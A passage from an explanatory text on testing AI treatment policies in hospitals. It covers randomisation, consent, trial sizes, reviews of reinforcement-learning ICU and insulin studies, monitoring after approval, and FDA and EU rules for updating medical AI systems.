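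An even split isn't essential, and a smaller share exposes fewer patients to a drug that might be harmful:

| Share given the drug at random | Patients needed | Patients who get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52,000 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 27,500 | 2,750 |
| 20% | 15,500 | 3,100 |
| 30% | 11,800 | 3,500 |
| 50% | 9,900 | 4,950 |

Going from 5% to 20% gives most of the saving. A hospital worried about side effects could start at 20% and move to 50% once it has seen enough treated patients. If none of them has a severe side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 5% after 60 patients and 0.5% after 600.

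The patients must come from the group that clinicians are undecided about. If one eligible patient in five is in that group, the hospital would have to screen 49,500 eligible patients to find 9,900, almost as many as the 52,000 needed for a 5% lottery among all eligible patients. At 2,500 eligible patients a year, this would take about 20 years, so the hospital would have to work with others. The result would apply directly only to patients in that group.

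Because the hospital knows the exact probability of each treatment, it can reuse the data to evaluate other policies. If patients were split evenly between the two treatments, a rule such as "treat patients whose lactate is rising" agrees with the treatment that about half of them received. These patients all have the same weight, 2, so the effective sample is simply their number, about 4,950. The same is true of any rule that assigns each patient one of the two treatments.

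Even with randomisation, outcomes can go missing, and staff may not give the assigned treatment. As with orders and doses, the main analysis should compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, not the one they received.

Statistics alone also can't protect the first patients. With 1,000 patients split evenly between two treatments, the difference in mortality has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a drug that raised mortality by three points could easily go unnoticed. Doctors outside the study team should review individual deaths and severe reactions from the start. They also need a stopping rule that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

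#### Consent and equipoise

Randomising patients needs an ethical justification as well as a statistical one. The usual standard is *equipoise*, meaning uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Patients should normally know that their treatment will be chosen at random, understand the alternatives, and be free to refuse without losing ordinary care. Some countries allow ethics committees to waive individual consent in limited circumstances, such as some emergency research, but the hospital's data team should not decide that a waiver applies.

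A 5% treatment rate doesn't by itself show equipoise. Clinicians may be quite sure that the other 95% shouldn't get the drug, and a favourable estimate from confounded records isn't a strong reason to overrule them. Varied practice is better evidence of equipoise, particularly if clinicians disagree about the same patient. The hospital could show several clinicians the same case descriptions and randomise only the kinds of patient they disagree about.

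Randomisation is unacceptable when good evidence already favours one option, or when the patient has a specific reason to avoid one, such as an allergy. Clinicians should be able to keep a patient out of randomisation if they believe an option would be worse for that patient. The hospital also shouldn't randomise where a mistake could cause severe, irreversible harm that staff couldn't detect in time to act. These exclusions leave gaps in the data, and for some patients it may be right to keep the current policy.

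#### Many small randomisations

Some interventions consist of many small decisions, such as whether a phone should suggest a walk. A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each decision separately and measures what happens soon afterwards. Zhao credits HeartSteps, the physical activity study mentioned earlier, with helping to establish the method.

Suppose 100 people each reach 40 decision points, and their phones randomly send a suggestion at about half of them. This gives researchers 4,000 random choices to compare. If people go for a walk about half the time, the estimated effect of a suggestion has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Randomising each person only once would give a standard error of 10 points. The smaller figure assumes that one suggestion doesn't affect the response to the next, which may be wrong if people tire of them.

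Such a trial estimates the effect of one suggestion when the others are given at random. Evaluating a fixed sequence of 40 decisions would still require weights of up to 2⁴⁰. Zhao adds that a good short-term outcome may not lead to lasting health, and that researchers could not ethically randomise high-risk treatments as quickly as phone messages. In a hospital, the method might suit reminders to recheck a patient's glucose, but it wouldn't suit a drug judged by deaths within 30 days, because nobody could tell which of 40 decisions affected the outcome.

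### A controlled trial of the whole system

Randomising the drug shows what the drug does, but installing the system could have other effects. Alerts might take up time that staff would otherwise spend with patients, or the advice might arrive too late to use. A trial of the whole system includes these effects because it compares all patients under the system with all patients under usual care.

A trial needs about 39,600 patients in two equal groups to rule out a one-point rise in mortality if the system makes no difference. The 10% policy needed only 520 records because that calculation assumed the change could affect only the additional 5% of patients who would get the drug. We can't assume this in a trial of the whole system, because the alerts might affect everyone.

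Small changes are therefore hard to prove beneficial in a trial of the system. If the drug lowers mortality by two percentage points and the system gives it to an extra 5% of patients, overall mortality falls by 0.1 points. Detecting that fall takes about four million patients, while detecting the drug's two-point effect by randomising the drug itself takes 9,900. A sensible plan would be to establish the drug's effect first, then use a trial of the system to look for large harms and measure outcomes that respond more quickly.

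Doctors who treat patients in both groups may also apply the system's advice to the comparison group. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because outcomes within a ward tend to be alike. The number increases by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs twice as many patients.

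### What has been tested on patients

Very few learned treatment policies have reached this stage. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on intensive care, from a search that ended in March 2022. Every paper reported that its policy outperformed clinicians, but every comparison used historical data, and no paper showed that a policy had improved patients' outcomes. The reviewers judged all 36 papers to have a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the papers evaluated their policies.

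In a later review of all kinds of intensive-care AI, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) found 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024, of which 40 used reinforcement learning. Only 25 of the 1,263 (2%) had reached real-time testing or beyond, and none had reached full use in practice. Real-time testing can be silent, so some of the 25 may not have affected anyone's treatment.

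Work on insulin dosing has gone further, to a trial in patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a system that learned to adjust insulin for hospital patients. After simulations and a blinded review of its recommendations, the researchers tried it on 16 patients. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe low-glucose episodes. But the trial had no control group, and hospital patients would probably improve anyway when doctors adjust their insulin every day.

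*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what appears to be a later version of the same system, run in three Chinese hospitals. The 149 patients had poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, and all gave written consent. For five days, half received doses that the system recommended and doctors confirmed on their morning rounds, while senior specialists chose the doses for the other half.

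Patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time with glucose in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to six points, so the system was non-inferior. They did not prove a benefit, since the interval includes zero. A six-point loss would mean nearly an hour and a half more each day outside the target range, which another hospital might consider too much.

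In the trial, finger-prick readings in the specialists' group averaged about 9.1 mmol/L over the day. If the earlier patients were similar, most of their fall from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L could have happened without the system.

Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial shows what happens when they almost always follow its advice, but not how much their right to refuse protects patients. Nobody in either group had a severe low-glucose episode, but with 75 patients in the system's group, the true rate could still be about 4%. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom insulin errors may be more dangerous.

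The trial could be this small because time in range is a continuous outcome that staff can measure within days, and because the tolerated loss was half of the expected standard deviation. Doctors can also correct a poor insulin dose the next day. A sepsis policy intended to reduce deaths has none of these advantages.

Other insulin trials provide little evidence about policies learned from past treatment. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers seven randomised trials found in a search up to 24 July 2026, none published after 2025. They include the trial by Ying and colleagues, as well as trials of insulin pumps, dose calculators and a conversational system. None found an increase in severe low-glucose episodes, but the trials were generally small and short. One had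 six participants and tested a neural network designed to reproduce the doses of an existing controller, so it could not show whether a new policy is safe.

### Why an approval expires

A trial evaluates a system with particular patients, staff and habits, all of which change. If clinicians accept 90% of the advice during the trial and 50% two years later, the hospital has a different policy even though the software is the same. A new drug may also make the old recommendations obsolete. Zhao recommends monitoring the treatments given, outcomes overall and in subgroups, overrides, and data quality. A large change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the earlier system or a new prospective test.

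Watching mortality alone would be too slow. With 2,500 eligible patients a year, the hospital would have about a 30% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point rise over its earlier mortality rate within a year, and it couldn't easily tell whether the system or a bad influenza season caused the rise. Changes in recommendations and overrides show up sooner, but they don't show whether patients are better or worse off.

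The system also changes the records that the hospital would use to check it. If everyone now gets the drug, the new records contain no untreated patients, and the hospital can't tell whether the drug still works. Randomly leaving 5% of patients untreated would preserve some evidence. The next 10,000 records would then reverse the treated and untreated proportions of the original lottery and estimate the drug's effect with the same standard error of 1.84 percentage points. Leaving patients untreated is acceptable only while the drug's benefit remains uncertain. If a trial has shown that the drug saves lives, the hospital can't withhold it to keep its data informative.

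Retraining on the new records can make the system overconfident. Suppose clinicians followed its advice 200 times in a state where they had previously given that treatment five times. A count-based method such as SPIBB would then treat the choice as common in existing practice and well supported by data, even though most of the examples exist because the system recommended it. The 200 outcomes are evidence about the treatment, but if everyone in that state received it, they provide no comparison with other treatments. Zhao describes a similar loop in which a system gives a group fewer resources and the group then appears to benefit less, which seems to justify giving it even fewer.

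Follow-up of this kind seems uncommon. A review cited by Berkhout and colleagues found that only 9% of AI products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a prospective study for surveillance after approval.

### Rules for changing a system in use

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Under FDA guidance issued in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan might allow a manufacturer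 to retrain a sepsis system each year and release the new version if it passes specified tests. Extending the system from adults to children would probably require a new application.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation currently requires higher-risk devices to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses them. Significant changes generally need its approval too. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to the American plan. It requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but if the system continues to learn after release, changes specified in advance and covered by the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to medical devices.

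Neither the FDA guidance nor these EU laws set a minimum number of patients for an update. The manufacturer must propose and justify its own tests, so the tolerated loss, the error rate and the amount of data are open to argument in each case.

A plan also needs to specify what each update will be compared with. If each version's mortality rate is allowed to be up to one percentage point higher than the previous version's, mortality could rise five points over five updates without any update failing its test. Comparing each update with the original practice would prevent this, but the evidence on that practice becomes less relevant every year.
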